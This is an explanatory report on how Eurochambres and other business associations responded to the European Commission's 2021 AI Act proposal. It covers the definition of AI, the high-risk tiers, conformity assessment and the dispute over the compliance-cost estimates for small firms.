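# Eurochambres' response to the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

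## Eurochambres and the law proposed in April 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments sit, adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Much as under older EU laws on machinery and medical devices, a firm must show that a system meets a set of requirements before selling it for certain sensitive uses. Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce and industry, represents firms that build such systems and many more that buy them. Most of these firms are small, and they care about whether a company of ten or fifty people can meet the same obligations as a large one.

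### Whom Eurochambres represents

Chambers of commerce are regional or local bodies that advise firms, support training and represent business interests to public authorities. In a note for a Commission platform on tax, Eurochambres (2024) traced its founding in 1958 to the creation of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Its members are 43 national chamber associations and two transnational ones, according to RCCI's *EUROCHAMBRES*, a Bulgarian chamber's page about the network. These associations cover some 1,700 regional and local chambers, with more than 20 million businesses between them. Over 93% of the businesses are SMEs, which under the EU definition have fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The 20 million figure doesn't measure how many businesses support Eurochambres, because Germany, Austria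 and several other countries make chamber membership compulsory by law and many of these firms never chose to join.

National associations shape Eurochambres' common positions. According to DIHK's *Eurochambres*, Germany's association, a founding member, brings German positions into the committees and governing bodies, and its business surveys supply part of the data for the Eurochambres economic survey. A Eurochambres position paper is therefore likely to be a compromise between national associations.

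BusinessEurope works in a similar way, but its members are national federations of industry and employers. The federations nominate experts, who debate each proposal in working groups until they reach a consensus. According to BusinessEurope's *Policy committees and working groups*, this produces about 100 position papers a year. SMEunited brings together national organisations of crafts and small firms, so it does not answer to large companies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents small firms in the digital sector, which are more likely than most to build AI systems themselves.

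Eurochambres is broader than any of these. In an older paper on a planned European institute of technology, it called itself the only European body to serve every sector and every size of business. That breadth is useful in responding to an AI law, but also awkward, because the same chamber may represent both the software company that sells a recruitment tool and the hotels and hauliers that use it. Buyers can gain from strict duties on the seller, at least until the seller raises its price.

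### "Think Small First" and the SME test

Nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Eurochambres (2020) published a position paper on the EU's SME Strategy, a package of measures for small firms that the Commission had issued in March 2020. Much of the paper concerns the pandemic, finance, skills and trade. In the pages on regulation, Eurochambres makes its general case about EU law. In its own business survey, 84.9% of SMEs called complex administrative burdens a significant obstacle to doing business in the EU. This result reflects a broad complaint and doesn't measure what any single law costs the firms.

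Eurochambres wanted member states to stop gold-plating, or adding national requirements to EU ones. The AI Act leaves less room for this than a directive would, because a regulation applies directly in every member state, while each country writes a directive into its own law. Eurochambres also wanted the Commission's new "Fit for Future" platform to start looking for unnecessary burdens as soon as possible, and it asked for practical help for companies that had to adopt digital tools in a hurry because of the pandemic.

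AI came up only in passing. Eurochambres welcomed the idea of having at least one Digital Innovation Hub with a focus on AI in each member state. These hubs help companies adopt new technology. It warned that AI and growing stocks of data would make it easier to single out a company, its owners and its staff. It also found regulatory sandboxes "an interesting approach". It used the term for trials of new legal solutions that would give lawmakers better evidence, whereas the sandboxes in the 2021 proposal were supervised settings in which firms could test AI systems before selling them.

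The requests on regulation are based on the principle "Think Small First", which the EU took up in the Small Business Act of 2008 (a policy programme, not a binding law). Lawmakers who follow it start from what a small firm can manage, instead of writing a rule for large companies and adding exemptions afterwards. The argument is that compliance has fixed costs, since a company of ten people has to read the same statute as a company of ten thousand and write many of the same documents, but has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

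The SME test puts the principle into practice as part of the impact assessment, the Commission's analysis of a proposal's options, costs and benefits. Officials should establish which SMEs a measure would affect, consult them, estimate the effects, and consider lighter alternatives or special relief. The guidelines behind the test do not bind the Commission. Eurochambres' *Position on Better Regulation* (2026) still complains that departments apply them unevenly, and calls for the test to become mandatory for every new initiative, ideally with costs and benefits broken down by company size. It cites a finding by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, that on average only 40% of them fully estimate costs. The SME filter, an early screening of planned laws by national SME envoys, dates from 2022, too late for the AI proposal.

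### Definition and tiers of risk

Whether a firm had to read any further depended on the definition of AI. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) set two conditions. Developers had to have built the software with at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The software also had to be able, for objectives that humans define, to produce outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings. Annex I listed:

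- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and inference engines;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Most people now use "AI" to mean machine learning. On a literal reading, the annex also covered statistics and optimisation, which are much older and are used in ordinary business software, from sales forecasts to delivery planning. Denmark objected to this in comments that the Council circulated in November 2021 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). It pointed to common statistical systems that had existed for decades, and proposed adding that an AI system operates "with a level of autonomy".

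The Danes also disliked putting the techniques in an annex that the Commission could update by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission wanted that flexibility so that the law would keep up with the technology, and the European Parliament's summary of the proposal includes the phrase "single future-proof definition". But a small firm planning a product cannot fully rely on a list that officials can extend.

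Most duties depended on what a system was for, which limited the harm from a wide definition. The Commission sorted uses into four tiers.

| Tier | Uses | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Subliminal manipulation, or exploitation of age or disability, likely to cause physical or psychological harm; social scoring by public authorities; real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
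| High-risk | AI in certain regulated products; listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Detailed requirements and a check before sale or use |
| Transparency only | Chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes | Duty to inform people |
| Unregulated | All other uses | No new duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

Pingen (2021) gives the spam filter as an example of an unregulated use. The tiers could overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to disclose that it is a machine and also meet the high-risk requirements.

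A system could become high-risk through product-safety law or through a list of uses. Under the product route, the AI system had to be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex II, or be such a product itself, and that law had to require a third party to assess the product before sale. Section A of the annex covered machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. Section B covered vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships, but the Commission left these to their sectoral laws and applied only one article of the AI proposal to them.

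Annex III listed high-risk uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. A system intended for a listed use counted as high-risk even if nobody had shown that the system itself was dangerous. The Commission could add uses by delegated act, but only within the eight areas and only if they posed at least as much risk as uses already listed.

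The entry on credit scoring exempted systems that a "small-scale provider" put into service for its own use. The term covered micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 staff. A company with 120 staff could be an SME under the EU definition but not qualify for the exemption.

### How conformity assessment would work

Most duties for a high-risk system fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The provider had to manage risks throughout the system's life and use training data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". It also had to write technical documentation and instructions, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Conformity assessment is the check that the system meets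 these requirements before it is sold or used.

For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider would carry out the check itself. The proposal called this internal control, and it had three steps:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the documented procedures by which it ensures compliance, meets the conditions in Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation and judges whether the AI system meets the requirements.
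3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale, agree with the documentation.

Because no external assessor takes part, a small firm does not have to wait for one, but it must decide on its own when a data set is "complete".

The alternative is assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The provider applies to a body of its choice, which assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. The body gets full access to the training and testing data, and to the source code if it needs it and explains why. It can demand further tests or run its own. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate valid for at most five years and carries out periodic audits. The provider also needs the body's approval for later changes that could affect compliance.

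Biometric identification was the only Annex III area in which a provider might initially have to use a notified body. The provider could choose internal control instead if it had applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If neither existed, it had to use a notified body. AI in the products of Annex II, Section A, would go through the product's existing procedure, with the AI requirements added. The proposal would also let the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III areas by delegated act.

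After a system passed its assessment, the provider would sign an EU declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking, which toys and machines also carry. The provider would also register Annex III systems in a public EU database and keep the documents for ten years. A substantial modification would require a new assessment. If a system kept learning after sale, changes that the provider had determined in advance and documented would not count as substantial modifications.

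### A small firm with a CV-screening tool

An imaginary company of twelve people sells software that ranks job applications. The software uses machine learning, trained on past hiring decisions, so it falls under the proposal's definition of AI. Even if the company had written the selection rules by hand, the definition's entry on logic-based approaches might well have covered it. None of the bans applies. But Annex III lists the screening and filtering of applications under employment, so the tool is high-risk whatever the size of the seller or the customer, even if a recruiter reads every CV afterwards.

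The company needs a quality management system with thirteen elements, from a strategy for regulatory compliance to a framework of staff responsibilities. Article 17 allowed it to implement these in proportion to its size, but did not specify how a company of twelve people should do so. The company must examine its hiring data for bias, because a model that learns from past decisions can reproduce past preferences. It may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary for this purpose, under safeguards. It must document its design choices, the origin of its data and its test results, and build the tool so that a recruiter can understand the ranking and override it. It then completes the three steps of internal control, signs the declaration, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool.

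After the first sale, the company must monitor how the tool performs and keep whatever logs it controls. If a malfunction breaches fundamental-rights law, for instance by discriminating against women, the company must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. If it retrains the model in a way it had not planned and documented, and the change affects compliance, it must repeat the assessment.

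The provider's customers are deployers, people or firms that use an AI system professionally. The 2021 proposal called them "users". They must follow the instructions, make sure the data they feed in are relevant, watch for problems and keep logs. A customer that substantially modifies the system, or markets it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties.

Article 55 offered small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, information campaigns, a channel for questions where appropriate, and lower fees for conformity assessment. The lower fees would not help this company, because it has no notified body to pay.

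### The consultation

Before it had a legal text, the Commission held a public consultation in 2020 on its White Paper on AI, a discussion document published that February. The proposal of April 2021 began a second round, in which anyone could comment on the articles of the draft law. *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), published by the law firm Cooley a week after the proposal, gave the deadline as 22 June, but the period ran until 6 August 2021, the closing date given in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, a page from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. A legal commentary on JD Supra reported 304 submissions.

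By then, Parliament and the Council could also change the text, deciding on an equal footing under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. Cooley explained that the Commission would summarise the feedback for them. Parliament provisionally assigned the file to its internal market committee, and the briefing *Artificial intelligence act* lists Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's amendments. An association that wanted different wording now had to win over members of Parliament and 27 governments. Eurochambres' obvious route to the governments was through its national members.

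## What Eurochambres asked for in 2021

A search did not find a 2021 position paper from Eurochambres, a submission to the consultation or a response to the 2020 White Paper, though all three may exist. Eurochambres' later position paper, *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)*, dated 2 March 2023, covers a companion law about compensation for damage caused by AI and comments on the AI Act where the two laws overlap. It is weak evidence of what Eurochambres wanted in 2021, because Eurochambres wrote it almost two years after the AI Act proposal, while Parliament was still negotiating its own version of the Act.

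Other associations' views from that year are easier to trace. DIHK (Eurochambres' German member), BusinessEurope and two groups representing small firms each took a position. None wrote on behalf of Eurochambres, but they addressed the same draft and many of the same concerns.

The Commission had also heard from business before it wrote the draft. In the 2021 proposal's explanatory memorandum, it counted 1,215 replies to the White Paper consultation, of which 352 came from companies and business associations. Only 222 of these were from individual companies, and 41.5% of those, or about 92, were SMEs, so the Commission depended heavily on associations to learn what small companies thought.

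### The definition of AI

Business groups wanted the law to cover less software. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), published on 27 October, called the proposal's definition of AI too broad. BusinessEurope preferred the definition from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that had advised the Commission. That definition would focus on systems that "display intelligent behaviour" and act with some autonomy. Small Business Standards (2021), which represents SMEs in setting technical standards, also found the proposal's definition too broad. It singled out points (b) and (c) of Annex I, which cover logic-based and statistical approaches.

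Removing points (b) and (c) would have left only machine learning. Most firms could then have told whether the law applied from how they built a product. But a lender could have avoided the law by replacing a trained model with hand-written rules, even if it still rejected the same applicants for the same poor reasons.

The expert group's definition would probably have excluded less than BusinessEurope hoped. In its 2019 paper, the group accepted that AI systems can use symbolic rules, and it counted search and optimisation as AI. Only the words "intelligent behaviour" and "autonomy" could have narrowed the definition. A company with an old sales-forecasting program would have had to decide whether the program was intelligent, which is hardly easier than checking it against a list of techniques.

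The Commission knew of these complaints. It reported in the memorandum that respondents in 2020 had mostly asked for a narrow, clear and precise definition of AI. It answered that the definition should be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible, and that most duties depended on how AI was used. *AI Act*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, reports that the Commission's 2021 SME test found that most SMEs would be unaffected for this reason. The European Commission (2024) repeated the argument about the adopted law in reply to a parliamentary question.

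This is convincing for a haulier that plans its routes with optimisation software, since route planning is not on the list of high-risk uses. It is less convincing for a firm whose product is sold for a listed use, such as a company that has sold the same simple statistical formula for ranking job applicants for fifteen years. Because that use is high-risk, the definition alone decides whether the company has nearly all of the new duties or none. The dispute over the definition's breadth therefore mattered mainly to makers of older, simpler tools in the areas listed in Annex III.

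In its 2023 paper, Eurochambres wrote that the effects of the liability directive would largely depend on how the AI Act defined an AI system, high risk, provider and user. It also thought businesses should be able to gauge a law's effects from the beginning, without waiting years for courts to settle what the provisions mean. Both remarks are arguments for a clear definition, which could still be broad. Eurochambres did not say in the paper that the definition was too wide.

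### How to measure risk

Almost everyone supported regulating AI by risk. BusinessEurope welcomed the approach, and the Commission counted most respondents to the White Paper as explicitly in favour. On the day of the proposal, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance issued a statement, *Artificial intelligence act*, that called the approach balanced. The Alliance liked the combination of strict rules for high-risk AI and regulatory sandboxes. In 2023 Eurochambres endorsed the aim of an "ecosystem of trust" and was glad that the liability rules would apply mainly to high-risk systems.

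The disagreement was over how to decide which systems are risky. DIHK wanted the classification to take account of the actual risk a system poses. It also asked for pragmatic duties with as little bureaucracy as possible, and for consistency with existing EU rules. A later DIHK paper dates this position to 5 August 2021, the day before the consultation closed.

The Commission had chosen a fixed list of uses instead. Under the employment entry, a tool that only checks whether applicants for a driving job hold a licence could fall into the same class as one that predicts how well each applicant will perform. DIHK's method could keep the first tool out of that class, and it fits a risk-based law better.

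It would also give small firms more work at the outset, because a company must assess its tool's actual risk before claiming that the risk is low, and an authority may later disagree. A company with a legal department can handle this uncertainty more easily than one with twelve employees. A fixed list covers some harmless products, but anyone can read it in a few minutes.

In *Artificial intelligence*, an opinion article published the day before the Commission's draft, Gondard-Argenti (2021) proposed a different way to help small firms. She warned that a legal framework could hamper small companies by being too restrictive or too broad, and urged policies that were tailored to the smallest firms but that large ones could also adopt. This applies the "Think Small First" principle to AI. The Commission's tiers, by contrast, put a two-person company selling an exam-marking system in the same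 category as a multinational selling one.

Consumer groups had the opposite complaint, that the Commission's proposal regulated too little. In *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), a press release issued on the day of the proposal, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) objected that the rules dealt with "a very limited range of AI uses and issues". It was especially concerned about economic harm from AI products and services. Agence Europe (2021), a Brussels news service, reported on 7 October that BEUC wanted the law to cover more types of AI and to prohibit certain practices.

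The text of the proposal supports BEUC on economic harm. The bans on manipulation and exploitation required likely physical or psychological harm, so they might not cover an AI system that got customers to overpay, and Annex III did not list online shopping as an area. The Commission said in the memorandum that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other manipulative practices. DIHK reasoned the same way in its request for consistency, but BEUC evidently did not think those laws were enough.

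### The contents of Annex III

Small Business Standards thought Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, was too long. It wanted the Commission to revise the list because it included applications that "do not have a direct impact for the public", citizens or customers, or that were already common practice. Its example was point 5(b), on evaluating people's creditworthiness.

Credit scoring is a poor example of a practice with no direct impact on citizens. It is common, but a low score can prevent a person from getting a loan, and the Commission pointed out in the proposal's recitals that it can also affect access to housing, electricity and telephone services. A scoring system can also repeat old patterns of discrimination.

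Article 7 of the proposal also weakens the argument from common practice. Before adding a use to the list, the Commission had to consider, among other criteria, how widely the system was used or likely to be used. The Commission thus treated wide use as a reason for regulation, since a fault in a common system affects more people. A small supplier of such a system has sold it for years to customers who expect no change, and now has to document software that its former employees may have written. That difficulty supports a longer transition, or lighter duties for existing products, more than it supports removing credit scoring from the list.

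The exemption in point 5(b) for small-scale providers would help a small lender that built its own credit-scoring system, but not a ten-person software company that sells credit scores to banks. The software company is closer to the kind of firm that writes and follows technical standards.

The Commission could use its delegated power to add entries to the list but not to delete them, so an association that disliked an entry also had reason to get it removed before the law passed. If an entry later proved unnecessary, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law. The Commission would review the list every year, so small firms could expect additions more readily than deletions.

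Small Business Standards wanted SMEs to have more say in advisory bodies and asked for them to participate in the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the group described in Article 57. It wanted their participation to reflect the fact that 99% of EU companies are SMEs, and feared that multinationals, their associations and publicly funded research organisations would otherwise have too much influence. The Commission had planned a board of national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor, so businesses of any size could take part only if the board invited them as outside experts.

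In its 2023 paper, Eurochambres gives no view on the entries in Annex III. It calls the definition of "high-risk" one of several problematic terms and leaves the matter to the negotiations on the AI Act.

### Conformity assessment and standards

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance had been very positive in April, but it became more critical once its task force on AI and standards had studied the draft. In *European AI Act*, a summary of the task force's position paper, the Alliance still welcomed a single set of rules for all 27 countries, because small companies would not have to deal with different national laws. But it found conformity assessment complex and costly, and complained that SMEs were under-represented in the bodies that write standards.

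These two complaints are connected. The requirements in the 2021 proposal were general. For example, a provider had to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the text gave no figure. Harmonised standards would turn such words into tests and procedures, and a provider that followed them would be presumed to comply. This could help small firms more than large ones, because a small firm has nobody to work out what "appropriate" means.

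However, people who write standards spend years in committees, usually at their employers' expense, which large companies can afford. If large companies dominate the work, the standard may assume a compliance department, several layers of approval or test facilities that a small firm does not have. Fewer firms can then use the presumption of compliance in practice, even though it is legally available to all of them. Small Business Standards made SME participation in standardisation one of the main demands of its press release of 10 September 2021, *Artificial intelligence act*, and warned that the proposal would probably hamper innovation and overburden SMEs.

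Small Business Standards based part of its criticism on a misreading, or at least a loose description, of the draft. In a footnote to its paper, it said the Commission was proposing certification schemes, similar to those for cybersecurity, for all AI applications from sectors without existing regulation, and objected that SMEs could not absorb the cost. The Commission did not propose this, and even for the systems listed in Annex III it left nearly all assessment to the providers. The cost of self-assessment is a separate and more serious question.

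The Commission had largely followed business opinion in choosing between self-assessment and outside checks. More than half of the White Paper respondents who expressed a view on enforcement, and business associations in particular, favoured self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards. The Commission also reasoned that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with uses such as recruitment, and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. It limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase", so small providers had no assurance that the limit would last.

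The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil-society groups, questioned the high-risk requirements themselves. Its opinion on the proposal, *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, listed their "risk-mitigating effect" among the matters that needed improvement. If a system can meet every requirement and still treat people badly, having a notified body check those requirements may not prevent the harm, and the small firm would have paid for paperwork that left its customers' applicants little safer.

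### What Eurochambres wrote about liability in 2023

The liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, dealt with damage caused by AI systems after their sale. It covered fault-based claims between parties without a relevant contract and would have made those claims easier to prove. A court could order a provider or user to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing the damage, and could presume a breach of duty if the defendant did not comply. Under certain conditions, the court could also presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output.

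The evidence would presumably include technical documentation and logs that the AI Act requires. A twelve-person company might therefore write its documentation for an authority and later have to give it to someone who is thinking of suing. Eurochambres wanted to limit this. It asked lawmakers to:

- restrict disclosure requests to people with a concrete and clearly identifiable interest;
- consider allowing orders only against the defendant, and not against a large group of third parties;
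- set a reasonable period for answering a request before the claimant can go to court;
- protect security and access-control mechanisms as well as trade secrets.

Eurochambres' most fundamental objection was that most member states' procedural law has no such stage before a lawsuit. It also questioned whether the EU's power to harmonise internal market rules was a sufficient legal basis. On causation, it argued that the draft confused illegality (the breach of a duty) with fault, and it suggested that Article 4(1) refer to "non-compliance with a relevant duty of care".

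Eurochambres noted that businesses can also be victims of faulty AI. It welcomed new rules that they could use, since the EU's product liability law was limited to natural persons. A hotel that loses money because of a faulty AI booking system has much the same difficulty as a consumer in finding out what went wrong.

A business harmed by an AI system may not know whom to sue. Eurochambres pointed out that under Article 28 of the AI Act proposal, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a high-risk system can become its provider, and it concluded that one system could have several providers. It wanted those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it, and it wanted a way to identify the right defendant early. The proposal partly dealt with this, because the original provider stopped being the provider once someone else changed the purpose. But a victim who dealt only with the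 final user would still have to find out that the purpose had been changed.

Eurochambres also objected to one of the presumptions against users. The liability draft allowed a court to presume causation if a user had breached the duty to feed in relevant data. Eurochambres argued that irrelevant data should not count as such a breach, and that the problem was incorrect or biased data. The distinction is not entirely clear, because accurate data can still produce a worthless result if it is irrelevant. This could happen if an employer used a tool designed to rank engineers on accurate CVs from drivers.

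## What compliance would cost a small firm: the Commission's estimates and the dispute over them

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a company €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system. Eurochambres was one of almost fifty business associations that signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which put an SME's initial costs at up to €319,000 and attributed that figure to the Commission too.

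Both figures derive from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the costs for the Commission. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The figures differ so much mainly because the lower one covers work on a single AI system, while the higher one covers a company-wide quality management system and outside audits.

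### Pricing the requirements

The calculation starts with a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. Renda and colleagues converted this figure from $200,000, the middle of a price range for custom-built AI that they took from commercial websites. They counted a system costing €340,000 as two units and doubled its compliance costs. This method made it easy to scale the estimate up to the whole economy, but it is a poor fit for small firms because reading the law takes just as long for a system that costs half as much.

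For each requirement, the researchers listed the tasks a company would have to do, estimated how long each would take using standard German government tables, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. The tasks came to about 343 hours, or €10,977. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time added €18,300, bringing the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. Experts at the workshops objected that €32 was too low for AI specialists, but the researchers kept it because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector.

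The Commission counted only part of this total as a cost to providers:

| Requirement | Study's estimate | Commission's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Moved to the user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out for firms that follow standard practice |

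Moving human oversight to the user makes sense, since a recruiter, for example, checks how software has ranked job applicants, not the company that made it. But many users are also small firms. The European Commission estimated that oversight would cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which matters to Eurochambres because far more of its members buy AI than build it.

Renda and colleagues also deducted the cost of work that firms would do without any law. They estimated this deduction rather than measuring the work in companies. They ranked 17 sectors by how heavily each uses data, then assumed that the IT industry would save half the cost and that other sectors would move towards IT's level by 2025. The average discount was 36%, which reduced €29,277 to €18,629.

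The Commission also took off about a third, but only after removing the cost of robustness and accuracy. That item makes up 37% of the study's total, about as much as the whole discount, so the Commission seems to have deducted some routine work twice. Its three remaining items add up to €10,780, and the second deduction brought them down to €6,000–7,000.

The total cost to the economy also depended on how many systems would be high-risk. The researchers assumed 10% and admitted that nobody knew the real share. The Commission assumed 5% to 15% and estimated a cost of €100 million to €500 million for the whole EU by 2025. The percentage doesn't affect an individual firm's costs, which depend on whether its own product is high-risk.

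### Outside assessment and quality management

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two kinds of outside assessment. In the first, a notified body would examine a single product, and the provider would pay €16,800 to €23,000, mostly for about 50 hours of the body's time at €300 to €400 an hour. The researchers thought this plausible because a basic French security certificate for IT products cost €25,000 to €35,000. But experts told them that notified bodies for medical devices rarely examine software this way, since nobody can test it exhaustively.

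The alternative was an audited quality management system. For a company of 100 people that had none, the researchers estimated €193,000 to €330,050 in one-off costs, including the assessment of one product. Running the system would cost another €71,400 a year: €62,400 for a full-time employee and €9,000 for the annual audit. Most of these figures came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who based them on medical devices. Six of the eleven workshop participants who answered a survey considered them the most realistic estimates.

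To adapt the numbers to smaller firms, the researchers treated half of most one-off costs as fixed and let the other half rise with the number of staff. They treated the €71,400 as entirely fixed. For a provider with 50 employees and one high-risk system, the first year looks like this (rounded to the nearest thousand euros):

| First-year cost | Quality management system in place | No quality management system |
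|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system, with training and documents | €7,000 | €63,000–123,000 |
| Outside audit of the system | €24,000–49,000 | €24,000–49,000 |
| Information security system and its audit | €47,000 | €47,000 |
| Documents and outside review for one product | €10,000–28,000 | €10,000–28,000 |
| Running costs | €71,000 | €71,000 |
| **Total** | **€159,000–202,000** | **€216,000–319,000** |

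The left-hand total is probably too high. The researchers wrote that a company with an existing system already pays for its day-to-day oversight, but they still counted the full €62,400. Without that item, the range falls to €97,000–140,000. But neither column includes the five requirements from the previous table, which would add up to €29,277, although some of the documentation may overlap.

A firm that sells several systems can spread the cost, because each further system adds only €10,000–28,000 for its own documents and review. Without an existing quality management system, the 50-person firm would pay €113,000–173,000 per system if it launched two in the first year, and €51,000–86,000 if it launched five. The five requirements apply to every system separately, so their cost per system doesn't fall in the same way. Few small firms would get the full benefit, since the European Commission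 assumed that most SMEs develop only one or two AI applications a year.

Most providers of systems listed in Annex III would assess their own compliance, so they would need a quality management system but no outside audits. Without payments to outside assessors, the cost for the 50-person firm that has to build its quality management system from scratch would be €156,000–231,000. By the same formula, the company of twelve with the CV-screening tool would pay €132,000–188,000. The cost per employee would be €11,000–16,000 in the smaller firm, compared with €3,000–5,000 in the larger one.

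This supports the argument behind "Think Small First", that fixed costs weigh most on the smallest companies. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the company employs one person solely to look after its quality management system. A company of twelve is unlikely to do that, and Article 17 allowed it to adapt the system to its size. If a fifth of someone's time were enough, the estimate would fall by about €50,000.

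### What the SME test concluded

The Commission's figure of €6,000–7,000 includes none of the set-up costs. The Commission considered quality management systems only where a notified body would check them, and it assumed that companies in that position already had one. It added €3,000–7,500 for the outside review of a product's documents. Neither amount covered a small software company that would have to build its first quality management system without any outside check.

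The Commission's SME test used a low estimate of the compliance cost for one high-risk system, €6,000–7,000. It compared this with average annual value added, which was €174,000 for an SME and €69,000 for a firm with fewer than ten employees. For the smaller firm, one such system would take 9–10% of a year's value added. Large companies' average value added was €71.6 million.

The Commission accepted that the costs would in principle burden small providers more than large ones, and that sandboxes and free testing facilities, whose value it could not estimate, would not fully offset this. It still concluded that the requirements would not create a barrier to market entry, but added that the costs might discourage some SMEs from entering certain high-risk markets. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance similarly warned that conformity assessment might push innovative solutions out of the market.

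The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) explains that small providers would not be exempt because software from a small company can affect millions of people. This is a good reason to apply the same safeguards, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. The summary says that SMEs would bear "similar costs as large companies".

The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains the Board's two verdicts on the impact assessment. The Board rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. It could not tell how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate, or whether fixed costs would keep SMEs out of the market. It also asked for a better account of SMEs' views and of the risk that companies would develop some high-risk systems outside Europe.

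The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021 but repeated its main objection that the Commission had neither clearly justified its cost levels nor given their sources. It wanted a detailed explanation of where and why the numbers differed from the supporting study. In the final version, the Commission named the study and described its deductions, but the main cost discussion omitted the study's estimate of a set-up cost of up to €330,000.

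Eurochambres and SMEunited later co-wrote BusinessEurope's *SME Test Benchmark 2022* (2022), which reviewed the Commission's SME tests and rated 26 impact assessments. The AI Act's assessment scored 7 out of 10, the same as the Digital Services Act's and well above the 3 for the EU's carbon border levy; the highest score was 9. The three associations credited the Commission with including a full section on SMEs and specific cost estimates in the AI Act assessment. They criticised it for not separating micro, small and medium-sized firms, and for leaving the value of the support measures unclear.

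The score measures how well the Commission followed its own procedure, so an assessment could earn points for quantifying the effect on SMEs even if the numbers were too low. Still, the associations had the study in 2022 and did not dispute its estimates or the Commission's use of them.

### The 17% figure

The opposite error soon became common. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had published a paper on the cost of the AI Act, claimed that the law would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, explained the error in a September 2021 reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*.

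The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study put at a tenth of the total, and it assumed a company that did none of the required work already. The Center seems to have multiplied 17% by the study's highest forecast for all AI investment, about €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, to get €31 billion. With the 10% share and the discount for routine work, the study's figures for the same years total €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessment.

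CEPS also rejected the Center's claim that 35% of the economy was high-risk. The Center had counted whole sectors such as education and finance, whereas the proposal covered particular uses within them. The Center had also warned of costs of up to €400,000 for a small business with one product. CEPS suspected that it had added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's running costs of €71,400. This objection is weaker, because a company of 100 people without a quality management system could pay that much in its first year under the study's assumptions. The Center's mistake was not saying that the figure was an upper limit for that kind of firm.

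Others still used the figure after the correction. *The Potential Impact of the European Commission's Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, an article from ISACA, an association of IT governance professionals, again applies the 17% to all AI investment, which produces a cost of €11.9 billion for 2025 alone.

### The costs that the study left out

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Parliament to carry out its own assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he asked why the estimates ignored second-order costs, such as AI projects that SMEs would never start because compliance was too expensive. He also asked about the cost of legal advice, consultants and staff diverted from other work, and he thought the €32 wage was unrealistic.

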